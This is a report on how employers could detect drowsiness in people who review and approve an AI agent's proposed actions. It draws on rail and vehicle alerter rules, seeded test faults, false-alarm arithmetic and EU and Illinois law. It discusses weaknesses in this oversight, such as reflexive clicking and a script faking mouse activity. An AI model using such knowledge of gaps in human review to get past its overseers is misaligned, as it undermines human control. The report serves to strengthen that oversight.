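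This makes pupil responses a possible sign of the vigilance decrement, which eyelid measures detect poorly in rested people. But light affects the pupils far more strongly than attention does. Martin and colleagues enclosed the screen to keep out other light and chose patterns of equal brightness. When a reviewer switches from a dark code editor to a white web page, the change in brightness alone would cause a large pupil response.

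The software also needs the time of each event. The arrival of a permission prompt could serve as the event if every prompt had the same brightness and appeared in the same place. But according to *Blink before and after you think* (2008), people tend to blink just before and after mental effort, and the pupil cannot be measured during a blink. For now, pupil responses seem better suited to laboratory studies of reviewers than to use at an ordinary desk.

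### Short reaction tests

An employer could instead interrupt reviewers for a brief reaction test. *Physiological Indicators for Real-Time Detection of Operator's Attention* (Bjegojevic, Leva and colleagues, 2022) explains that researchers keep looking for alternatives because a missed response reveals a lapse only if the lapse coincides with an event that needed a response, and because measuring reaction time continuously is impractical in most workplaces.

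A test can also wake people up. A 1996 FAA report on fatigue warns that a two- or five-minute flicker test just after an exhausting eight-hour day may show no change, because switching to a different task lets people recover. It recommends taking measurements during the work. A reviewer who has been skimming commands for hours may likewise do well on a three-minute button-pressing test, then return to skimming. The test could still identify someone severely short of sleep, which would be useful before a night shift.

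### Locomotive alerters and the reflex click

Railways have long used a simpler check, an alerter that monitors whether a train's engineer is using the controls. If too much time passes without any input, it gives a visible and audible warning, and it applies the brakes if the engineer still doesn't respond (ISHN, *NTSB to railroad industry*, 2015). The engineer can reset it with a simple action such as pressing a button.

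People can press a button while they are barely awake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, raised this problem after a freight train passed a stop signal near Delia, Kansas, at about 2:15 a.m. in July 1997 and struck another train. The engineer, who died, had probably fallen asleep. His locomotive had no alerter, and the NTSB concluded that one might have helped him stay awake. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999) went beyond the standard device, calling for "a cognitive alerter system that cannot be reset by reflex action". The railway regulator had already begun research on preventing engineers from resetting alerters while dozing, but the contractor withdrew, saying there was no market for the technology.

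A collision at Hoxie, Arkansas, in August 2014 revealed another weakness. Both members of one crew had fallen asleep, and both died. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains*, they had switched on a device that sounds the horn in a repeating pattern, and the alerter treated each repetition as a sign of activity, so its alarm never sounded. One of them even turned the horn off 44 seconds before the impact. Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2016) quotes the agency's medical officer, who compared this to hitting the snooze button on an alarm clock.

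A permission prompt that needs only a click has the same weakness as a standard alerter, because a half-asleep reviewer can answer it by reflex. If the software counts any mouse movement as activity, a script that moves the pointer could make the reviewer appear active all night. An eyelid monitor has an advantage over an alerter because it does not depend on such responses. Asking the reviewer what a command would delete comes closer to what the NTSB wanted, because nobody can answer that by reflex.

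### An aid that points to missed information

Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, used an eye tracker to draw people's attention to what they had missed, whereas most monitors try to detect an inattentive person. Their 25 participants were students, most of them in military training. Each commanded a simulated mission, overseeing three computer-controlled drone operators who searched for missiles along a convoy's route. When an important change occurred, such as the loss of a drone, the system showed a message, a change of colour or a flashing box only if the participant did not look at the relevant part of the map display within three seconds.

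Everyone did one trial with the aid and one without, in either order. The researchers scored each trial out of 100, with half the score for the convoy's remaining health, 35 percent for speed and 15 percent for reporting late air strikes. Scores were higher with the aid overall, but the improvement was significant only among people who did the unaided trial first. Those who began with the aid scored about the same both times.

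Practice may explain this pattern even if the aid has a real benefit. If the aid and a first round of practice each add five points, people who start without the aid gain ten points in their second trial. People who start with it lose five points when the aid is removed and gain five from practice, so their scores stay level. The results fit this explanation, but also one in which the aid helps only people who already know the task. Jei and colleagues recommend a new experiment in which separate groups work with and without the aid.

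How the aid worked is also uncertain. In interviews, 88 percent of participants said they had not noticed the cues, though a few described using the messages to decide where to send the remaining drones. The aid did not significantly speed up people's decisions after an interruption. The researchers excluded two participants' aided trials because they could not calibrate the eye tracker.

The experiment used a live monitoring task and did not test tired people or measure eyelid movement. A similar approach could still suit review work. Before accepting an approval, the software could highlight any changed file the reviewer had not looked at.

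### Seeded test items

Giving reviewers deliberate faults is the most direct way to find out whether they catch them. Airports already do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Real threats are so rare that screeners become less inclined to report one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the added images make threats more frequent, give screeners feedback on their performance and provide a measure of it.

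An employer could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands among the requests that an AI agent sends for approval, as in Anthropic's experiment. The imitations would have to be realistic, or reviewers would learn to recognise them. Frequent tests also make reviewers more suspicious. This benefits safety, but reviewers may catch a larger share of the planted commands than they would of real ones without testing.

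Seeded items take time to add up. The number needed to estimate a catch rate is:

Number of items = 1.96² × catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ margin²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. Estimating a catch rate near 50 percent to within 10 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 97 seeded items. At three items a shift, that takes about 32 shifts, or more than six weeks of full-time work. A reviewer who catches about 90 percent would need only 35 items, or 12 shifts.

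An employer can learn almost nothing about a reviewer from a single shift. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 50 percent will, by chance, miss all three items on one shift in eight and catch all three equally often. Comparing the first half of the shift with the second takes longer still. The employer would need about 65 shifts to collect 97 items in each half, and the margin on the difference between the halves would be about 14 points. Pooling the results of ten reviewers would provide 97 items in little more than three shifts, but the result would describe the team rather than any one person.

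A camera records far more than three events a shift. At the laptop rate, a reviewer blinks about 4,700 times in eight hours. Those blinks do not show whether the reviewer caught anything, so they cannot replace the seeded items. In the meantime, they could show which stretches of a night were unusual for that person, so a colleague could recheck approvals from those stretches first.

The employer could also use the camera to decide when to plant the items. If the software planted half of them at random times when the eyelid score was high and half at random times when it was low, the employer would gradually learn whether these reviewers missed more items when their scores were high. If they did not, the employer would have good reason to remove the camera.

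### A proposal for the missing validation study

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on human oversight is largely conceptual work and controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and has only begun to examine how people oversee AI systems in real settings. The study proposed here, which nobody appears to have carried out, would also be controlled, but its task should be as close as possible to the reviewers' normal work. It would test whether an employer could predict missed faults better from eyelid data than from time on shift and reading time alone.

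The study would need about 40 experienced reviewers of varied ages, including some who wear glasses. Each would work four four-hour sessions in random order, at least a week apart: one by day and one by night after eight hours in bed, and one by day and one by night after two nights of five hours in bed. Participants should have been awake for the same length of time at the start of every session, so that the researchers can separate the effects of short sleep from those of the time of day. Because people sleep badly during the day, the researchers would need wrist monitors to check how long participants had slept.

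The reviewers would approve or reject an AI agent's proposed actions at their own pace, taking only their usual breaks. Each session would contain 20 seeded faults at random positions, and the researchers would rotate the faults so that each appeared equally often in every condition. The reviewers would first complete a full practice session, because practice can easily hide an effect or look like one, as in the drone experiment.

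A desk camera would record the reviewers' eyes throughout. The researchers would want to compare it with a more precise instrument, such as infrared eyewear, but Dunn and colleagues found signs that two infrared devices can interfere with each other. The researchers should test for this beforehand and, if necessary, use the eyewear in extra sessions. They would also log how long each request stayed open and ask reviewers for a KSS rating every hour.

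The main outcome would be whether the reviewer missed each seeded fault. The researchers would also count rejections of harmless actions, because a reviewer could catch every fault by refusing everything. They would then predict each miss from time on shift, reading time and the difficulty of the fault, and test whether the prediction improves when they add the eyelid measures from the preceding 20 minutes and any long closure in the last few minutes. Replacing the eyelid measures with the KSS rating would show whether asking people how sleepy they are works as well.

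To avoid overstating how well the camera predicts misses, the researchers should set all thresholds and the method of extracting blinks before they examine the misses. They should build the predictions on half of the reviewers and test them on the other half. They should also count gaps in the recording as part of the result, because a monitor that predicts misses well but has no valid data for a third of the night would have limited use.

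Forty reviewers would encounter 3,200 seeded faults in total. If they miss 50 percent when alert and 60 percent when drowsy, the researchers would need about 385 faults in each state to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because results from the same reviewer tend to be correlated. If a fifth of the faults fell in drowsy stretches, there would be 640 drowsy-state faults, so the study could detect a difference of ten points, but probably not one of three or four.

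Chen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this design, since it combined eyelid recordings with 40 cases whose answers were known. It didn't include sleep-restricted readers or night sessions, the two conditions in which an eyelid monitor is most likely to be useful. If the monitor provided no information beyond reading time even under those conditions, an employer would have little reason to expect more from it on an ordinary afternoon.

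## What should happen when the system reports a drowsy reviewer?

Even a monitor that predicted missed faults well would raise false alarms. The share of alarms that are false determines what an employer can reasonably do about each one.

### How many alarms would be false?

This example uses an eight-hour shift divided into 96 five-minute windows, and a detector with 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. The table compares a shift in which the reviewer is drowsy in 2 percent of the windows with a bad night on which they are drowsy in 20 percent. All these inputs are illustrative.

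| Number per shift | 2 percent drowsy | 20 percent drowsy |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsy windows | 1.9 | 19.2 |
| Correct alarms | 1.5 | 15.4 |
| False alarms | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Drowsy windows without an alarm | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 25% | 80% |

Both columns assume the same detector, which flags 80 percent of drowsy windows and 5 percent of alert ones. The easier shift has 94 alert windows and two drowsy ones, so the detector would average about five false alarms and fewer than two correct ones. Real alarms could be less reliable than this, because the eyelid measures that Wilkinson and colleagues tested had a specificity of only 83 to 88 percent, compared with the 95 percent assumed here.

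When drowsiness is rare, improving specificity helps far more than improving sensitivity. If the detector found every drowsy window on the easier shift, 29 percent of its alarms would be correct. If its sensitivity stayed at 80 percent but its specificity rose to 99 percent, 62 percent of its alarms would be correct.

An alarm at three in the afternoon should therefore prompt a less disruptive response than the same alarm at four in the morning. In the afternoon, the reviewer's manager might only ask for a KSS rating. At night, after a short sleep, an immediate break is easier to justify. Reviewers who find that three out of four alarms are false will probably start dismissing them without thinking, much as people click through permission prompts.

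### What feedback changed for truck drivers

In *Pilot Test of Fatigue Management Technologies*, Dinges, Maislin and colleagues (2005) tested whether tired workers do better when they can see how drowsy they are. They followed 38 truck drivers, 26 in Canada and 12 in the United States, through four weeks of ordinary work. Devices in the trucks recorded data throughout, but the drivers received feedback only in the last two weeks.

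The feedback came from three devices. The CoPilot camera, which had failed to detect a sleepless night in an experiment by Jackson and colleagues, displayed an eye-closure score from 0 to 99. A wristwatch estimated how well the driver could perform, based on recent sleep. A lane tracker scored how steadily the truck stayed in its lane, and sounded a warning if the truck left the lane abruptly without signalling. The researchers also switched on a fourth device, which made the truck easier to steer in crosswinds.

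With feedback, the drivers' eyes were closed less at night and their trucks weaved less. In the combined analysis, they also slept 45 minutes more per day on days off, though this result was barely statistically significant. The average increase was 14 minutes in Canada and an hour in the United States, where the drivers worked mostly at night.

On workdays the drivers slept no longer than before, about six and a quarter hours in Canada and five in the United States, possibly because they had no time for more. An employer whose roster leaves reviewers five hours for sleep should not expect a drowsiness score to make up for the lost sleep.

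The drivers also took a PVT twice a day, and they did worse on it when they received feedback. Lapses per test rose from 3.1 to 4.6 at night in the American group and from 2.0 to 3.9 by day in the Canadian group. Dinges and colleagues suggest that the effort of attending and responding to the devices left the drivers less alert for the test.

The order of the weeks may also explain this result. Every driver had the weeks without feedback first, so that habits learned from the feedback could not carry over into them. By the fourth week, the drivers may have been tired of pressing a button for ten minutes twice a day. The order also makes the good results less certain, because the weather, the traffic or the drivers' familiarity with the equipment could have changed between the two periods.

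The improvements are also hard to attribute to the camera. The steering device could have reduced the weaving on its own. Drivers saw scores for their eye closure and lane keeping as they drove, so they may have tried to improve those scores, whereas the PVT was a separate check. The drivers rated the camera low and preferred the devices that monitored the truck. Two weeks of feedback is too short to show whether people would later start to ignore it.

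The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration and Transport Canada paid for the trial. One author worked for the American agency, and staff from the companies behind the devices contributed to the research. Equipment failures caused the loss of about a quarter of the data.

*The Drowsy Driver Warning System Field Operational Test* (Hanowski, Blanco and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial with a better design for testing an alarm. Researchers randomly assigned 79 truck drivers to use a device that warned them when their PERCLOS was too high, and 24 to a control group. The trial, for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, collected about 46,000 hours of driving data. The report covers how the data were collected, but not whether the alarm improved safety.

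Abe also cites a study in which scores on the Johns Drowsiness Scale fell when people received feedback in real time. A lower score shows that their eyelids behaved differently, which is weaker evidence of better attention than a fall in missed signals.

Feedback can also distract. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* states its main finding in its title, and cites driving research in which alerts with sound increased both urgency and annoyance. A constantly changing drowsiness score beside a proposed code change would give the reviewer one more thing to watch. It might be better to show the score at breaks and interrupt the work only when the reviewer needs to act.

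### How vehicle rules grade the response

Regulators and safety programmes have already set rules for what a car should do when its driver seems drowsy. These rules differ in how much evidence of drowsiness they require and how far the car may act by itself.

The least demanding rule is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which requires a drowsiness warning in most new vehicles. The system must warn the driver by the time their sleepiness reaches 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may do so at 7. It must work without biometric information such as facial recognition. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, such systems rely mainly on steering, and the EU requires separate monitoring for distraction.

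To gain approval, a manufacturer must test the system on at least ten people. The system's average sensitivity must exceed 40 percent, or 35 percent in tests on open roads. Alternatively, the manufacturer can show statistically that the system's sensitivity would exceed 20 percent for about 95 percent of people. The European Commission set these thresholds at levels it considered attainable with immature technology.

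These acceptance criteria contain no limit on false alarms, although the regulation requires manufacturers to minimise errors in real driving. A system that warned everyone all the time would have a sensitivity of 100 percent, so an employer could not take a similar approval as evidence that a monitor's alarms were usually right.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves in their lane until they need the driver to take over. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs within the last 30 seconds indicate otherwise. These signs can include blinking, eye closure, a deliberate movement of the head or body, and use of the controls.

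If the car cannot confirm two signs, it warns the driver immediately. Within 15 seconds, it demands that they take over, and within another four seconds it makes that demand more insistent. If the driver still does not respond, the car carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as coming to a stop.

A driver must be attentive as well as available to take control. When the driver grasps the wheel in response to the demand, the car also checks their attention, for example by confirming that they are looking mainly at the road. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) likewise treats availability and engagement as separate parts of readiness. The same distinction applies to a reviewer, who can be awake and in the chair without having read the command.

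Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, as ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) notes, but they set out the most detailed scale of responses. The table lists the criteria from Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026).

| Driver's state | Criterion | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsy | KSS above 7, or an equivalent | Warns the driver or suggests a rest area; makes its collision and lane systems more sensitive |
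| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | Gives a more urgent warning; makes those systems more sensitive or takes over steering and speed while assisting the driver |
| Asleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more | The same as for a microsleep |
| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for 6 seconds or more, or gaze not back on the road 3 seconds after a distraction warning | Slows down and brings itself to a safe stop or a very low speed |

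The car can earn points for a warning and for an intervention. Making a collision system more sensitive includes having it react at least 200 ms sooner than it would for an attentive driver. This is a useful response to an uncertain alarm because a false alarm does an alert driver very little harm.

Euro NCAP also allows for false detections. The car may return to its normal settings if continued monitoring shows that the driver is attentive again, but the driver may not restore them by hand. A reviewer's software could follow the same principle, because a half-asleep reviewer could cancel the precautions by reflex if it took only one click.

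Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), test drivers close their eyes on purpose, for up to four seconds to imitate a microsleep and up to seven to imitate sleep, so passing does not prove that a car detects real sleep. The laboratory checks that the warning comes within 0.2 seconds of the right moment. For drowsiness, it relies mainly on the manufacturer's evidence. Test drivers also note irrelevant warnings on public roads, and Euro NCAP can withhold points if a feature would seriously annoy people. An employer could copy the timing check and the check for irrelevant warnings in an afternoon, but would learn only whether the alarm worked as designed.

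### A graded response for reviewers

A reviewer's software can also match its response to the evidence. The following scale is a proposal, and its eye-closure times come from driving. A car at 110 km/h travels about 61 metres in two seconds, but a permission prompt stays on the screen while the reviewer's eyes are closed. An employer might therefore tolerate longer closures in review work than in live monitoring.

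| What the monitor reports | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| Eyelid measures well above the person's baseline over 20 minutes | Ask for a KSS rating and offer a break |
| One closure of 1 to 2 seconds | Sound an alert, and require a second reviewer for irreversible actions until the person has had a break |
| A closure of 3 seconds or more, or several shorter ones | Hand over the work, hold actions that can wait and re-check recent approvals |
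| No response to the alert | Pause the agent and send a colleague to see whether the person is well |
| No valid data | Correct the camera, and use the precautions for an unknown state |

The truck trials and vehicle rules above provide no test of these measures on people who review an AI system's actions. The case for each measure depends on its cost and on evidence from other work.

**A break** is the simplest response. The National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016) describes alerts as a prompt for drivers to rest or use another validated countermeasure, and as information for changing their schedules. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break restored performance during a long watch. This supports breaks for people worn down by the task, but it does not show that a break makes up for too little sleep the night before.

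If every alarm on the easier shift led to a 15-minute break, the reviewer would lose about an hour and a half, more than an hour of it to false alarms. A nap might help more than coffee and a walk. But in the experiment by Wörle and colleagues, drivers who had just woken were worse at taking over control of their cars, so the reviewer would need time to wake up properly before approving anything.

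**A handover** makes more sense when the system keeps reporting drowsiness, because repeated breaks would use up much of the night. It requires another qualified person on duty or on call. The new reviewer also has to learn what the agent is doing and why, and may miss a problem that the first reviewer had begun to suspect. A colleague who has worked the same night shift may be just as sleepy, so the employer should check that person for drowsiness too.

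**A second reviewer** is most valuable for irreversible actions. Suppose a drowsy specialist catches 40 percent of harmful changes and an alert colleague catches 80 percent. If their misses are independent, both miss 12 percent (0.6 × 0.2), so together they catch 88 percent. In practice they would probably catch fewer, since a well-disguised change can fool both, and each may read less carefully knowing that someone else will check.

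Requiring a second reviewer adds at least one review per action, plus the wait for the second person. Because a monitor misses some drowsy periods, an employer should require a second reviewer for serious actions whether or not there has been an alarm. Deleting a customer database, for example, should need two approvals at noon as well as at four in the morning. After an alarm, the employer could extend the rule to less serious actions.

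**Holding actions** for a later reviewer takes the least staff time. Deleting old backups can wait until morning, but blocking an attack on a server may be too urgent to hold. The employer has to decide in advance which actions can wait, and the software must never approve a held action just because time has run out. The morning reviewer may arrive to find 60 held requests and rush through them.

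Pausing the agent resembles the minimum risk manoeuvre, but stopping is not always safe. If the agent is halfway through moving records from one database to another, an abrupt stop could leave both incomplete. Someone has to design a safe stopping point for each kind of task before the shift.

A colleague could **re-check earlier approvals**, because PERCLOS tracked lapses best over about 20 minutes. If a reviewer nods off at 4:10, the colleague would look again at everything approved since 3:50. On the easier shift, with six alarms, that could mean re-checking two hours of approvals, a quarter of the shift's work. Checking only the riskiest ones would take less time.

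A re-check cannot undo an irreversible action, such as deleting a file. For these actions, the employer could add a 20-minute delay between approval and execution, so that a drowsiness alarm during the delay could still stop the action. The delay would slow the agent even when the reviewer was fully alert, so it suits only actions that are both rare and serious.

Before such an action, the software could also require two signs of availability, as the UN rule does. These might be that the reviewer's eyes have been open and that the reviewer correctly types what the command will delete. Requiring both would also reject more alert reviewers than requiring one. If each check wrongly fails 5 percent of alert reviewers, and the errors are independent, nearly 10 percent will fail at least one.

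### Why the absence of an alarm is not proof of attention

The detector misses some drowsiness, so a night without alarms is imperfect evidence that a reviewer was attentive, though an organisation might want to cite it after an accident. On the bad night in the first table, the detector gives no alarm in about 77 windows, and the reviewer is drowsy in nearly four of them, or 5 percent. If the detector's sensitivity were 40 percent, the minimum average for EU vehicle approval in simulator tests, the reviewer would be drowsy in about 14 percent of the windows without an alarm.

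The system may also give no alarm because its camera could not record the eyes. Vehicle rules treat this as something the driver must know about. The European Commission requires a constant visual signal when the drowsiness system fails or something blocks its sensor. Euro NCAP expects a notice within ten seconds if a hat or dark sunglasses stop the system from working. Under the United Nations rule, a car that can monitor fewer than two signs that the driver is available must respond as it would to an unavailable driver.

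Even a perfect drowsiness detector would not flag an alert reviewer who approved a command without reading it. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Logging them as "attentive" would have wrongly implied that they were reviewing the commands effectively.

The label could also do harm by itself. Managers who see a row of green entries may drop the second reviewer or lengthen the shift. If a reviewer misses a fault, the organisation may use the log to blame them, although the camera never measured whether they understood the request.

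The log should record only what the instrument measured. An entry might show that the camera recorded the eyes for 91 percent of the preceding 20 minutes, PERCLOS was 3 percent, and no recorded closure exceeded one second. It should also include the thresholds and the software version, so that an investigator can later work out what the system could have missed. Evidence that a reviewer was paying attention to the requests has to come from the review itself, for example from whether the reviewer catches seeded faults.

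## Is it lawful and fair to monitor reviewers' eyes?

An employer who logs a reviewer's eyelid closures is recording data about that person's body. The European Union's AI Act and data-protection law both limit such records, and a biometric privacy law in Illinois has led to lawsuits over cameras aimed at drivers. A lawful system can still be unfair if it works worse for some reviewers than for others, or if it makes reviewers afraid to admit they are tired.

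### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that put a system in this class, such as recruitment and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls under one of these uses, and having a person approve the output is not enough to take it out of the class. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that tidies a company's own code usually would not.

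The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 14 does not mention sleepiness or cameras. It gives employers a reason to care about alertness, because a sleeping supervisor cannot monitor a system, but shorter shifts might satisfy it as well as an eyelid monitor.

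When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful when a person's involvement improves decisions rather than serving as a formality. Its recommendations include healthy working conditions and enough time for review. An employer who gives reviewers ten seconds per request would not meet the recommendation on time, even if the reviewers were fully alert.

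### Is drowsiness an emotion?

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Detecting drowsiness falls outside this ban. Recital 18 of the Act, which explains what lawmakers meant by emotion recognition, excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* repeats this example and adds that such a system may suggest when to take a break. The recital mentions pilots and drivers only as examples, and fatigue is the same physical state in a reviewer at a desk.

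The law is less clear if the software reports "inattention" or "disengagement". People don't usually call attention an emotion, and it doesn't resemble any of the emotions that Recital 18 lists. The guidelines also allow a university to track where students look during an online exam, because this does not reveal their emotions.

However, the same guidelines treat a school's use of an emotion recognition system to infer students' "interest and attention" as prohibited. One could read this as covering only software that infers attention from emotions. That reading is harder to apply to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. Its examples of prohibited systems include one that monitors the attention of students or teachers, and teachers are employees.

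The guidelines would more clearly prohibit an employer from measuring boredom, unless a lack of concentration posed a specific danger, such as when someone works with dangerous machines or chemicals. Even then, the employer could not use the data to assess performance.

The table applies these examples to a reviewer's software. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could disagree.

| What the software reports | Likely position under the ban |
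|---|---|
| "Eyes closed for 2.1 seconds" | Outside, because it describes a visible movement |
| "Drowsy" | Outside, because fatigue is a physical state |
| "Did not look at the third file" | Probably outside, like gaze tracking in an exam |
| "Inattentive" | Uncertain, and risky for an employer |
| "Bored" or "disengaged" | Probably inside, unless the safety exception applies |

The European Commission limits the safety exception to protecting life and health, so it does not cover property. Monitoring might qualify for a control-room operator whose lapse could send a vehicle into a road crew, or for a radiologist whose error could harm a patient. It probably would not qualify for a programmer who guards a customer database, even if losing the database would cost millions. The employer must also consider whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the same purpose.

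Changing the label from "bored" to "drowsy" would not necessarily avoid the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that expressions of emotion can be hard to distinguish from signs of fatigue. For example, the longer blinks that come with dull reading material could indicate sleepiness or a wandering mind. An employer who wants to avoid the ban should therefore report the eye closures without drawing conclusions about the reviewer's state of mind.

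### When do the high-risk duties apply?

The eyelid monitor may itself be a high-risk system, because Annex III covers AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, mentions tools that assess performance, monitor behaviour or affect whether someone keeps their job.

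A nightly score that managers use to assign shifts would probably fall into this category, but an alarm that only the reviewer hears and that leaves no record might not. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, for example by evaluating their reliability or behaviour.

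These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, along with Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Private employers may avoid the duties for longer if they install a monitor before the date that applies to it, because the rules apply to older systems only after their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

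Article 14 will require that someone can override a high-risk eyelid monitor once the duties apply to it. For example, a manager must be free to disregard an alarm about a reviewer who is awake.

### What data-protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to eye video in the European Union, regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect. A recording of an identifiable employee is personal data, so the employer needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for making it, and may collect only the data that purpose requires. Consent is usually a weak basis at work because an employee may feel unable to refuse. An employer would more often rely on a legitimate interest in safety and weigh it against the reviewer's rights. Continuous monitoring would usually also need a written risk assessment before it starts.

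The rules are stricter for biometric data that an organisation uses to identify someone. Eyelid timing does not normally identify anyone. But if the software recognises a reviewer's face to load their personal baseline, the employer is processing biometric data for identification. Loading the baseline when the reviewer logs in with a password would avoid this.

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because it doesn't require that the data can identify anyone. The same eye recording could therefore count as biometric data under the Act but as ordinary personal data under the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum criticises the Commission for applying the broader definition to the ban on emotion recognition, because under a recital in the Act the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR.

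Monitoring can breach the GDPR even when the data is not classed as biometric. In a 2022 case, Budapest Bank had used AI to analyse emotions in the voices of employees and customers on recorded calls. The Hungarian data-protection authority did not explicitly class the voice data as biometric, but it found several breaches of the GDPR and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It also required the bank to weigh interests separately for employees, because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable. An employer who monitors fatigue would have a stronger safety argument than the bank had, but the imbalance of power would be the same.

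Storing only eye-closure times helps, but the GDPR still applies. The camera records the reviewer's face, if only for a moment, and a list of closures under someone's name is personal data. If the list shows repeated daytime microsleeps that suggest a sleep disorder, it could also be health data, which has extra protection.

Processing each picture on the reviewer's own computer and immediately deleting it still has a large practical benefit, because nobody can later leak the video or search it for something else. A camera at 30 frames per second takes 864,000 pictures in an eight-hour shift, and on a laptop at home some of them may show the reviewer's family.

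Deleting all the video also disadvantages reviewers, who can then no longer prove that a three-second eye closure in the log was really a reflection in their glasses. One compromise would be to keep a few seconds of video around each alarm for a week and let the reviewer decide whether anyone may watch it.

### Illinois and cameras in trucks

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to inform people in writing and obtain a written release before it collects scans of their face geometry, irises or retinas. An employer may make signing the release a condition of employment, so the law gives a reviewer less power to refuse than European rules on consent do.

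People can sue over a violation without showing any further harm. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation, which would have made continuous monitoring very expensive. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method. An employer with 40 reviewers would then owe at most $40,000 for one kind of violation if it was negligent, or $200,000 if it was reckless, plus legal costs.

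Whether eyelid software scans "face geometry" is open to argument. It typically places dozens of landmarks on the face, which sounds like a scan, but it does not need to identify the person. In *Karling v. Samsara* (2022), a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss a truck driver's suit over dashboard cameras that allegedly scanned his face, but it did not decide whether the company had broken the law. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), which concerned photographs on Facebook, a federal appeals court in California held that the Illinois law does not cover a face scan that cannot identify anyone. An employer who keeps face recognition out of the monitor would have a better defence, though Illinois courts need not follow the *Zellmer* ruling.

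### The ALFIE audit

*Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, from the European ethical AI research project ALFIE, describes an audit, published in November 2026, of six models that classify drivers as alert or drowsy. Five of the models were publicly available, and Catalink, the company that ran the audit, had built the sixth. The researchers tested each model on full camera images and on images cropped to the face, for 12 combinations in total.

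They used about 2,000 images from three public collections of driving images, half of alert drivers and half of drowsy ones. Five people labelled each driver's apparent ethnicity and gender and noted any glasses or facial hair. The researchers compared the groups using the F1 score, which combines the share of drowsy drivers that a model finds (recall) with the share of its "drowsy" labels that are correct (precision):

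F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Across the 12 combinations, the gap between the model's scores for the best- and worst-served ethnic groups ranged from 27 to 42 points out of 100. African and Middle Eastern drivers were most often among the worst served. A model would have a 27-point gap if, for example, its "drowsy" labels were correct 80 percent of the time for two groups, but it found 80 percent of drowsy people in one group and only 40 percent in the other. It would score 80 for the first group and 53 for the second.

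| Characteristic | Statistically significant result |
|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Large gaps in all 12 combinations |
| Gender | Better detection for men in 7 |
| Glasses | Worse detection with glasses in 9 |
| Facial hair | Better detection with a beard in 9 |

A beard does not make drowsiness easier to see, so the models had probably learned accidental patterns in their training images. One model missed 31 percent of drowsy women and 15 percent of drowsy men, but its overall accuracy did not reveal this difference. If it made the same errors at work, a woman who was drowsy in 20 five-minute windows would get no alarm in about six of them, while a man who was drowsy equally often would get no alarm in about three.

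The two models with the smallest average gaps between groups looked fair only because they performed close to chance. An employer who asks a supplier about bias should therefore ask for each group's error rates as well as the gaps between them.

The audit tested single images, so it did not measure blink duration or PERCLOS. A system that compares each reviewer with their own baseline might have smaller gaps. If the images show only a few people from a group, that group's score could also reflect those individuals' faces. Even so, the gaps were large in every model, which is a good reason to test any monitor on the people who will use it.

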